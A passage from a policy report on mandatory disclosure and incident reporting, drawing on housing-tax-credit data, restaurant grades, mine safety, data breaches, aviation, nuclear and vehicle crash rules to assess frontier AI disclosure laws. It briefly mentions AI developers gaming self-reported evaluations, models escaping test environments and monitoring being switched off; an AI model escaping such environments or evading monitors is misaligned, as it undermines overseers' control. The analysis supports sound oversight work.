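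A wrong or missing date can have serious consequences for tenants in LIHTC housing, whose median household income was $18,200 at the end of 2019. Unlike tenants in some other federal programmes, they do not automatically get a voucher to help with the rent when a building's restrictions end. Aurand and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 100,000 homes have left LIHTC through qualified contracts since 1990.

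### Gaps in the tenant data

The 2008 law covers data on who lives in the buildings, and here the gaps are whole states or nearly whole states. HUD's *Tenants in LIHTC Units as of December 31, 2023* has no data for California because the state's agency was moving to a new reporting system. California has about an eighth of the homes in HUD's property database. Mississippi reported on 67 homes, down from 34,059 the year before.

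Even when agencies reported, HUD often could not link their data to the right building. It matched only 63.9 per cent of the properties in its database to a tenant report, with rates of 44.3 per cent in New York and 27.3 per cent in New Jersey. Four of the agencies that Aurand and colleagues interviewed wanted a single national identification number for each property to help them combine records from different federal programmes.

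Many fields were also blank. Race or ethnicity was missing for 39.7 per cent of heads of household, and for all of them in Florida, Nevada and Ohio. Alaska and Arkansas reported a disability status for every household, with 0.0 per cent having a disabled member. Rhode Island reported a status for only about a fifth of households, and every one of those had a disabled member. Some agencies probably enter "no" when they have no answer, while Rhode Island probably enters only "yes". A form needs separate answers for "no" and "unknown", because without them even a fully completed column can be worthless.

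### What reporting costs

HUD's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2025) estimates that each of 61 agencies spends 48 hours a year on the department's two forms, with 40 hours on the tenant form and eight on the property form. The total is 2,928 hours, which HUD values at $151,231, or about $2,500 per agency. *HUD's Annual Collection of Information on LIHTC Tenants* (Yoo, 2025) reports that an earlier notice gave the same hours but a cost of about $163,002.

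These estimates count only the agencies' work, so HUD's figure understates what the whole system costs. Owners and their managers also spend time collecting information from tenants and sending it to the agency. Agencies sent tenant data on 31,466 properties for 2023. If owners spent one hour on each property, at HUD's hourly rate, the additional cost would be about $1.6 million, more than ten times HUD's figure. That would still be tiny compared with the cost of the credit, and owners need some of the same information anyway to show that their tenants qualify.

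### The Housing Market Transparency Act

A bill before Congress would give HUD the job that GAO wanted a federal agency to have. Representative Steven Horsford introduced the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Housing Market Transparency Act* (2025), on May 6, 2025. It would require housing finance agencies to send HUD the following data on each building.

| Data | Would HUD publish it? | What it would add |
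|---|---|---|
| Development costs, including the main contractor's | No | Cost data that HUD now lacks |
| Ownership | Yes | More current information on owners |
| Whether the owner is a pass-through entity, a business whose profits are taxed as its owners' income | Yes | Information on the owner's legal form |
| Most recent habitability standards | Yes | The physical standards for the building |
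| Reason for a sale or other disposal, such as foreclosure or destruction | Yes | Why the owner no longer has the building |
| Date on which affordability rules expire | Yes | The date tenants need |
| Whether the owner has waived a qualified contract | Yes | Whether the owner could leave the programme early |
| Most recent inspection and habitability information | Yes | The building's condition |
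| Anything else HUD considers relevant | Yes | Room to add fields later |

An agency would have to submit the data within 18 months after a building is placed in service, then every year. HUD would set common definitions, help states build their systems, and try to avoid asking for the same facts twice. It would publish the data at least once a year. When a building left the programme, HUD would also collect data on the final owner or buyer, including whether the buyer was a nonprofit.

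The bill would do more for tenants than for researchers who study costs. The exception for development costs has a drafting error ("date" where "data" makes sense), but it is evidently meant to keep those costs out of the published data. HUD could analyse the costs and publish a report, but outside researchers could not use the public database to check HUD's work or repeat GAO's study. The list also leaves out syndicators' fees, floor area and building materials, so HUD would have to add them under the last item. The bill sets no penalty for agencies that report late or not at all, and it provides no money.

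The bill has not advanced since it was referred to two House committees on the day Horsford introduced it, according to CongressDocket's bill-tracking page, *Housing Market Transparency Act*. Congress passed a large housing package, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on July 11, 2026, but Horsford's bill is not on the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' list of Democratic bills in that package. If Congress does not pass Horsford's bill before the current session ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

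New York City's Local Law 44 of 2012 requires the city's housing department to publish information on individual housing projects that receive city money, including who develops them. Because the city both funds the projects and publishes the data, the data do not have to pass through a separate federal agency. But of the 12 agencies in GAO's study, this department was the one that combined contractors' fees with construction costs. Costs published for each project are comparable only if the entries use the same definitions.

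### Reporting before and after the money arrives

The LIHTC system is best at getting developers to account for a project once, when it is finished. GAO had to leave out only 16 projects, less than 1 per cent of the total, because an agency could not find the final cost certification (14 projects) or the certification was incomplete (two). An owner needs Form 8609 to claim the credit, and the agency needs the certification to settle the amount, so both have a reason to make sure the certification exists.

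Reporting is much weaker once tenants have moved in. The credit does not depend on HUD receiving a complete tenant form, and Aurand and colleagues found that HUD and the agencies had little power to make others supply better data. Some agencies struggled to get answers from owners. This difference in incentives probably explains much of why the tenant data are weaker than the cost certifications, although staff shortages and old computer systems also contribute. The same weakness could affect AI records that developers must update after launching a model.

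The records are useful despite these faults. In 2021, researchers used HUD's database to estimate that restrictions on as many as 3,131 properties, with 166,079 homes, would end within five years. A government can use this estimate to plan how much money it may need to keep homes affordable, but a tenant can't tell from it whether their building is included. Ohio's agency used its cost data to reject applications with costs far above those of similar projects. However, GAO found that few of the 12 agencies had systematically studied how their policies affected costs. The programme has therefore produced good evidence about why some buildings cost more than others, but very little about whether reporting those costs has lowered them.

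## Does mandatory disclosure change what companies do?

Companies sometimes improve after a disclosure law for reasons unrelated to the law. Accidents may already have been falling, or the scandal that prompted the law may have frightened managers into acting. The better studies therefore compare companies that had to disclose with similar companies that did not, and measure how much more the disclosing companies changed (a difference-in-differences design). This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and the best-known result in the field probably does not meet this condition.

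### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county passed an ordinance a month later, and from January 1998 its inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a letter grade to display in its window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for many years but had not posted the results for diners.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined inspection scores, tax records for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Because inspectors might have become more lenient, Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions for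 food-borne illness. These fell by 20 per cent, measured against the rest of California and against admissions for other digestive disorders.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that have since adopted grades, and found that people cited the health result in 61 per cent of the adoption debates they identified. They then extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation for the fall. A salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch, had begun in Southern California before grades were introduced, and cases were already falling. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues repeated the original analysis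 as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, they found the same "effect" there.

They also found a flaw in the statistical model, which assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. The effect disappeared when they allowed for separate trends and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison. A smaller effect remained when they used the whole state, but it also disappeared once they added campylobacter, one of the two leading causes of bacterial food poisoning.

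Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is the more convincing explanation, because Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, and the decline began about three years before the grades.

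Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so diners and restaurants probably did respond to the cards. It is unknown whether fewer people fell ill as a result, though there is some newer evidence for this from New York City. After the city introduced grades, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Letter Grade Program Linked to Declines in Salmonella Infections in New York City*. The study's author describes this as an association, not proof of cause.

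Where customers see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores there cut intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

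### Mines and workplaces

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. In response, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking, to require mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Owners also had to file a separate notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most serious hazards.

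The mine-safety regulator had already been publishing all of these records on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site, and adding up one owner's record across several mines was laborious. The law therefore tested whether putting known facts in front of more readers makes a difference. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent more at the affected mines, and injuries by 13 per cent more. The extra safety came with a fall of about 0.9 per cent in labour productivity.

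The most likely cause is pressure from investors. Companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent around a notice of an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with such notices. Funds that advertise socially responsible investment sold the most.

The main doubt about this study is that public anger over the disaster may have affected large listed companies more than private owners. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine-safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found that the two groups responded to it similarly. They also found no sign that inspectors had started downgrading serious citations to types that owners do not have to report. But mine operators themselves report injuries to the regulator, so under-reporting could explain part of the fall in injuries.

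Publicity about one company can also change how others behave. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began requiring its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would be named in a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to compare how other workplaces behaved near each kind of violator.

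In Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release reduced violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres by 73 per cent, or about 1.7 violations each. Serious accidents fell too. According to the published paper, OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft's conservative estimate was 40 or more, so the comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. Another weakness, discussed in Johnson's appendix, is that researchers can see violations only where inspectors go, and a press release may change where they go.

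The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that the press releases improved workplace safety only in areas with strong unions. They had no measurable effect where workers had little bargaining power. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers an argument for safer conditions, and unions give them the power to press it.

### Data breaches

In the OSHA and mining cases, government inspectors found the violations. Data-breach laws make companies report their own failures, which is closer to what AI laws require. Forty-five American states had laws by the end of 2009 that required companies to tell people when their personal data was lost or stolen. Lawmakers hoped that customers would protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment.

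States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states with a law to those still without one between 2002 and 2009. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an estimated 5.7 per cent in the working version of the paper and 6.1 per cent in the published one. The data are victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and many victims never complain or don't know how the thief got their details. Counting breaches would have been worse, because a disclosure law brings hidden breaches into the statistics and the count then rises even if security improves.

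*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examines which provisions of these laws matter. Kesari used a method called synthetic control, comparing each state that added a provision with a mix of other states, weighted so that their combined earlier record matched that state's.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must also notify a state regulator | About 10 per cent fewer |
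| The duty covers encrypted data | About 10 per cent fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected, or victims may sue | About 3 to 5 per cent fewer |
| Companies must send notices even when they judge the risk to be low | About 5 per cent more |

The increase in the last row is a reason not to require reporting of everything. One plausible explanation is that people who receive many harmless notices stop reading them. These estimates share the weakness of complaint data, and Kesari says earlier research conflicts on whether the laws work.

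Customers do not seem to punish companies much. In 2014 Home Depot, a chain of home-improvement shops, lost 56 million card numbers to hackers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot shops within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that had no Lowe's that close. The shops near a Lowe's should have lost more business if customers were angry enough to leave, but they did not in the ten weeks after the news.

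Hydari and colleagues conclude that breach laws may achieve nothing, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. They studied only one company, Home Depot, using debit-card payments handled by one bank. Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of 15 per cent, although the figures for customer visits make a fall of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. They also cite research on a retailer whose breach affected only one of its sales channels. Affected customers spent less through that channel, though the effect faded. Together with Kesari's results, the Home Depot case suggests that regulators are a greater threat to companies than shoppers are.

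### How report cards led doctors to avoid sicker patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how patients fared after coronary bypass surgery. The states wanted to steer patients to better surgeons and make the others improve, but a surgeon can also get a better score by operating on healthier people.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom two die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom four die. The death rate is 6 per cent. If the surgeon turns away half of the very sick patients, four of the remaining 90 die on average and the rate drops to 4.4 per cent, although the surgery is no better. Report cards adjust for how ill patients are, but a doctor who notices a risk the adjustment misses can still get a better score by refusing the patient.

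In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) compared these two states with others, using national records of older patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. They found that providers did select patients. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains. But overall, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The result covers only two states and the first few years, so it can't show whether surgeons eventually improved.

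Inspectors can also distort a measure. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, reports that restaurant grades became inflated in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently.

### Targeted transparency and the case against disclosure

In their theory of targeted transparency, Fung, Graham and Weil describe a cycle in which users act on the facts and companies respond. They argue that the information has to fit into the routines of both groups. Users need it when they choose, in a form that makes comparison easy, and companies need to see that users are choosing differently and why.

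The theory accounts for most of the results above. Moving mine-safety records from an obscure website into financial reports put them where investors already look, and managers could not miss the fall in the share price. Home Depot's customers heard about the breach but had little reason to act on it, since hackers had already taken the card numbers. Romanosky and colleagues cite a similar pattern for the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal programme that makes factories report their pollution. The companies whose shares fell most after the first reports later cut their emissions most. But the favourite example of the theory's proponents was the Los Angeles restaurant grades, and Ho and colleagues have removed the strongest evidence that those grades protected anyone's health.

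The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure rules mostly fail because they depend on a long chain of unlikely events. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and people must read them, understand them and decide better. Most people do not want to study a complicated decision, and many lack the reading or numerical skills to do so. A form complete enough to be accurate is usually too long to read. Even a good short form competes for attention with hundreds of others, from mortgage papers to privacy policies. Legislators keep requiring more disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and it can take the place of a rule that would have worked.

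This criticism is strong where disclosure aims to help ordinary people with unfamiliar choices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were also right to doubt the fall in food-borne illness, which they later called "sensational". But most of their evidence concerns consumers, patients and borrowers. The mining rule instead worked through investors, and telling regulators about breaches had at least twice the estimated effect of telling the people affected. Fund managers and regulators are paid to read such reports, read many of them, and can learn to recognize bad ones.

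Expert readers only partly solve the problem. Trivial reports can overwhelm a small agency just as they can a consumer, and some experts do not use the good data they have. Most of the housing finance agencies in GAO's study, for example, did not use their cost records. Kesari's estimates also do not show what regulators did with the notices they received.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

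The studies suggest that disclosure changes what companies do under three conditions: readers can compare companies, someone who reads the report has the power to act on it, and a company cannot easily improve the measure without improving its conduct. How well frontier AI meets these conditions depends on which facts a law requires companies to disclose.

| Fact disclosed | Can readers compare developers? | Who could act? | How could a developer game it? |
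|---|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Poorly, while developers choose their own tests | Regulators and business customers | Run fewer tests, or give the model weaker tools |
| Uses of models inside the company | Yes, if the law defines a use | Regulators and perhaps staff | Describe several risky uses as one broad use |
| Incidents | Only if developers monitor equally well | Regulators, customers and other developers | Monitor less, or classify an event as minor |

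Comparability is the easiest condition to meet. Restaurants in Los Angeles could be compared because one department inspected them all on the same scale. An AI law could similarly set common definitions of an internal use and an escape from a test environment. The developers that monitor least would still look safer than they are because they would miss more incidents, so a law should not rank companies by incident totals.

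The condition that someone can act on the disclosure is only partly met. Business customers can switch to another model, but internal deployment gives them little reason to. Investors could react, as they did to mine safety, if they expected fines or delays to follow. Employees of AI companies may be the nearest equivalent to the unionised workers in Johnson's study, because their skills are scarce and they can threaten to leave, but no study has tested this. The regulator is therefore the main reader of disclosures about internal deployment, and these will change little if the regulator can't demand a change or at least an explanation.

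The main weakness of mandatory disclosure for frontier AI is that companies could game it. Government inspectors produced the hygiene scores, mine citations and workplace violations, so a company could improve its record mainly by satisfying an inspector. An AI developer produces its own test results and logs, and could imitate the surgeons by skipping an evaluation that is likely to go badly. Plain facts that leave traces elsewhere, such as the date on which a model gained access to a system, are harder to game if an outsider has the right to check them.

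### Why the effects will be hard to measure

Even if an AI disclosure law works, its effect might never show up in the statistics, because severe AI incidents are even rarer than hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho and colleagues turned to the Los Angeles data because they were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that food poisoning admissions were so few and erratic that it would be hard for the trial to detect a 20 per cent reduction.

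Suppose frontier developers together average two severe incidents a year, occurring independently, and a new law cuts this to one. Over five years, the expected number falls from ten to five. But even if the law had no effect, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of five or fewer incidents. If the law cut incidents by 20 per cent, the expected number would be eight, and the chance of seeing eight or fewer without any effect from the law would be about one in three. Researchers would need decades of data to be confident of an effect that small, and the technology will change in that time.

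Studies of frontier AI disclosure laws also have hardly any companies to use as a comparison group. Christensen and colleagues could use mines whose owners did not have to report, and Romanosky and colleagues could use states without a law. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they operate across state and national borders, so a law in one large market may change their conduct everywhere. Smaller developers below a law's revenue threshold are a poor comparison because they run different models in different ways.

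Researchers could learn more from outcomes that occur often. They could measure how long developers take to fix a reported fault, or whether developers change their safeguards after another developer reports a failure. The second measure would directly test the effect that Johnson found among neighbouring workplaces. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, but a reporting law changes how many near misses companies record. A before-and-after comparison would therefore need records from before the law took effect, which only the developers have.

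## How do other industries make companies report accidents and near misses?

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have collected reports of accidents and near misses for decades, and several of their systems have become models for AI proposals. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries by seven design choices. The industries were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

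### Seven design choices

Aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines and other aircraft operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs.

| Design choice | Options | Reports to the NTSB | Reports to ASRS |
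|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, staff, users, victims, third parties; regulators or other bodies | Operators, to an investigator with no power to regulate | Individual staff, to a research agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| Whether harm has occurred | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Mostly hazards and near misses |
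| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open | NASA removes names |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, investigation or punishment | Investigation and publication | Publication |

The categories of harm form a sequence that starts with a hazard, a condition that makes harm possible, such as a model's ability to write malicious software. A hazard becomes a hazardous situation when the model is in a position to do damage, for instance after public release. The next stage is a near miss, such as when the model produces a political deepfake but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. Testers can find hazards before release, but incidents can be detected only once the model is in use, so different parties may need to report them.

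Across the nine industries, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, and companies usually send the reports to a regulator. Voluntary channels collect many of the less severe incidents, which are numerous. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none.

These industries also take reports from many kinds of people. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff. By one estimate, 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach its records. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of those reports and added information to another 7 per cent. Ordinary users, however, seldom contact a government. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per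 cent of the time and a public agency only 10 per cent. An AI regulator would probably miss most complaints unless companies had to pass on the serious ones.

Wei and Heim looked for common practices and did not measure whether each system reduces accidents, so their findings are better evidence that a practice is workable than that it saves lives.

### Aviation

Federal rules require an aircraft operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and after certain serious incidents even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The operator must file a written report on an accident within ten days. The NTSB investigates and publishes its findings, but it can't fine anyone. It lets companies and outside experts take part in investigations, which gives them early access to the facts and a reason to cooperate.

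Suppose instead that a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too far, but no other aircraft is near. The pilot may have broken a rule, but there is no accident to report. The pilot can still describe the mistake to ASRS, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the account to a public database. The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it normally waives the penalty as long as the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was not deliberate.

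Bommasani and colleagues attribute this immunity to the NTSB, but it has to come from the FAA because the NTSB has no penalties to waive. The FAA had NASA run the system because pilots were more likely to trust an agency that does not regulate them. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim conclude that its reports have revealed hazards that other sources missed.

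### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about an event quickly and explain it later. Wei and Heim cite the two main rules, 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73. As these stood in 2025, the deadlines depended on the event:

- **One hour:** the plant has declared an emergency.
- **Four hours:** the plant has begun a shutdown that its operating limits require, or its protection system has unexpectedly shut down a running reactor.
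- **Eight hours:** the plant has found a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job.
- **60 days:** for most of these events, a written report is due on the causes, the consequences and the steps the plant is taking to prevent a repeat.

The operator does not need to know the cause before it calls. Wei and Heim suggest a similar two-stage duty for severe AI incidents, so that a government can decide whether to respond while the developer is still investigating. The eight-hour rule is a useful precedent because it applies when a safeguard may have failed, whether or not any radiation escaped. A comparable AI rule could apply when a developer finds that its monitoring system was switched off, even if nothing went wrong in the meantime.

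The NRC publishes reports and can punish the companies that file them, so companies have less protection than they would under ASRS. The system probably works partly because the NRC stations inspectors at the plants, where a shutdown would be hard to hide. No government permanently stations inspectors at AI companies.

Countries also exchange nuclear incident reports through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. National authorities screen the reports and pass on those with lessons for other countries.

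### Automated vehicles

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

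The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash had one of these results:

- someone died or went to hospital
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
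- a vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only).

Companies report many of the less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month. The penalty for a late, incomplete or false report is up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the account. A company therefore can't delay its report by opening an internal investigation. Vaguer duties have failed in this industry before. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that avoided handing over documents by denying that a fault was related to safety, including one that later recalled vehicles for the same fault.

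The 2025 amendment removed a one-day deadline for some crashes and ended most duplicate reports, as well as the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had no crashes. This last change saves work, but a company that had no crashes now looks the same in the data as one that didn't report its crashes. NHTSA uses police reports, news stories and complaints to look for missing reports.

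NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that the order will produce 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on automated driving systems. Of the reports on automated driving systems, 2,810 would be due within five days and 2,615 monthly. Each report takes a company about two hours. NHTSA writes that the Level 2 forecast is consistent with the reports it has received under the new rules.

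The figures can't show which technology or company is safer, because companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far they drive them. NHTSA declined in 2026 to require mileage because it considers the order an early warning of possible defects and can ask for mileage if it investigates. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding which crash to examine, but NHTSA also publishes the reports, and mileage would make them far more useful to everyone else. Robotaxi operators could probably supply a monthly total easily. NHTSA also refused to require reports of near misses, which would be a much heavier burden because companies would have to decide what counts as one.

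### Cyber incidents

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, but its reporting duties are still not in force because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must first issue a detailed rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026. CISA also missed a September target before sending the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. In its *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026), dated December 1, the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects publication around the turn of the year. Until the rule takes effect, CISA relies on voluntary reports from most organisations outside the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting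 Form* (2026).

The final text of CISA's incident-reporting rule is not public, but the 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, such as hospitals, power companies and banks. They would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would have to update their reports and keep the related records for two years. CISA could issue subpoenas, and the government could go to court to enforce the law.

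Companies objected to the cost, the broad scope and the overlap with other rules. The complaint about overlap is well founded, since Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies already have at least 45 cyber reporting requirements. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a partial remedy, an exception for companies that report to another agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. An AI law limited to a handful of frontier developers should be much easier to finish than a rule for 316,000 organisations.

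Publicly traded companies already have a separate duty to tell investors about serious cyber incidents, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out. They must file a public notice with the SEC within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company makes that decision itself but may not delay it unreasonably. An attack that hurts many other people but hardly affects the company's finances might not count as material.

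| System | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation accidents | The accident or listed incident | Immediately |
| Nuclear events | The declaration of an emergency, or a listed event | One, four or eight hours |
| Automated vehicles | Notice of a crash, even if unverified | Five days, or the 15th of the next month |
| Critical infrastructure (proposed) | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours |
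| Listed companies | The company's decision that the incident is material | Four business days |

### When more reports mean a safer company

The number of reports a company files depends on four things:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share detected × share of those reported

Only the second term measures safety. Suppose robotaxi companies A and B both report every crash they detect, but A has better sensors and drives five times as far as B.

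| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 10 million |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 40 |
| Share detected | 95% | 50% |
| Reports filed | 95 | 20 |
| Reports per million miles | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |

Company A files almost five times as many reports, although its cars crash half as often per mile. Adjusting for mileage corrects most of this error, but the two companies then look about equally safe because company B fails to detect many of its crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to complain.

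*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies the same problem in AI, where raw incident counts don't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used. It proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. Choosing a measure of exposure is difficult for AI models. Counting conversations would give a brief question about cooking the same weight as a two-day task by an agent with access to a company's servers, so hours of unsupervised work may be a better measure for internal deployment.

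A second reporting channel can help estimate how many incidents a company misses. Suppose an AI developer reports 60 incidents, and its staff separately report 20 through a confidential channel. If 15 of those 20 are also in the developer's reports, the developer is probably reporting about three-quarters of all incidents, which would put the true total at about 80. This assumes that the two channels are independent. If both tend to miss the same obscure failures, the true total is higher.

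### Punishment and learning

A company that expects a fine for each incident it reports will look for reasons not to report. But without penalties, a careless company can report the same failure repeatedly and fix nothing. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and suggested that a government wanting both may need separate systems. In aviation, ASRS collects reports for learning, while the FAA can still punish airlines and pilots.

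The evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports is encouraging but limited. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits, though they might not act as they predicted. The large number of ASRS reports is better evidence, but nobody knows how many pilots would have reported without immunity.

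The railways' experience is a reason to be cautious about copying ASRS. The federal rail regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. One likely reason it has been less successful than ASRS is that rail workers can use it only if their employer joins, whereas pilots can report to NASA without anyone's permission. A confidential channel for AI company staff should therefore not depend on the company's consent.

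A safe harbour, which protects people who report in good faith from some or all penalties, also needs limits. ASRS excludes deliberate violations, so a pilot can't break a rule on purpose and escape punishment by confessing. A regulator can promise not to use a report as evidence but remain free to act on what it learns elsewhere. Full anonymity protects reporters more but makes it hard to ask them follow-up questions. Companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records, which is a good reason to require them to preserve logs, as CISA has proposed.

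### Where AI is different

An aircraft crash is usually obvious, even when its cause takes a year to establish. With AI, people may disagree about whether the system caused the harm. If a person follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and dies, the illness, the person's decision, the company that built the app and the developer of the model may all have contributed. NHTSA's order avoids a similar difficulty by covering crashes to which an automated vehicle allegedly contributed. An AI rule could likewise require a report when there is a credible allegation, and leave investigators to determine the cause.

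AI has few specialist investigators like those who examine aviation accidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that public databases of AI incidents cover many industries but lack such teams. The databases rely heavily on what journalists and volunteers can find out, so they contain little about failures inside AI developers.

Voluntary reporting may also be harder to establish. Wei and Heim point out that some of the FAA's programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee too. A pilot who reports to ASRS is one of many thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of a failure could identify the company even without its name.

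Many AI deployments can share one fault because they run the same model. A defective part can also affect every aircraft of one type, but a new AI model can reach millions of users within days. If a fault appears once in every million sessions and people start 50 million sessions a day, it will occur about 50 times a day, in products made by companies that may never share their reports with each other. Fifty separate reports a day could overwhelm a small regulator, while a single report could make the fault look like a rare accident. A better form would link every occurrence to one fault and record the model version, the number of known cases and the other products that use that version. Only the model's developer is likely to have all this information, even when someone else receives the first complaint.

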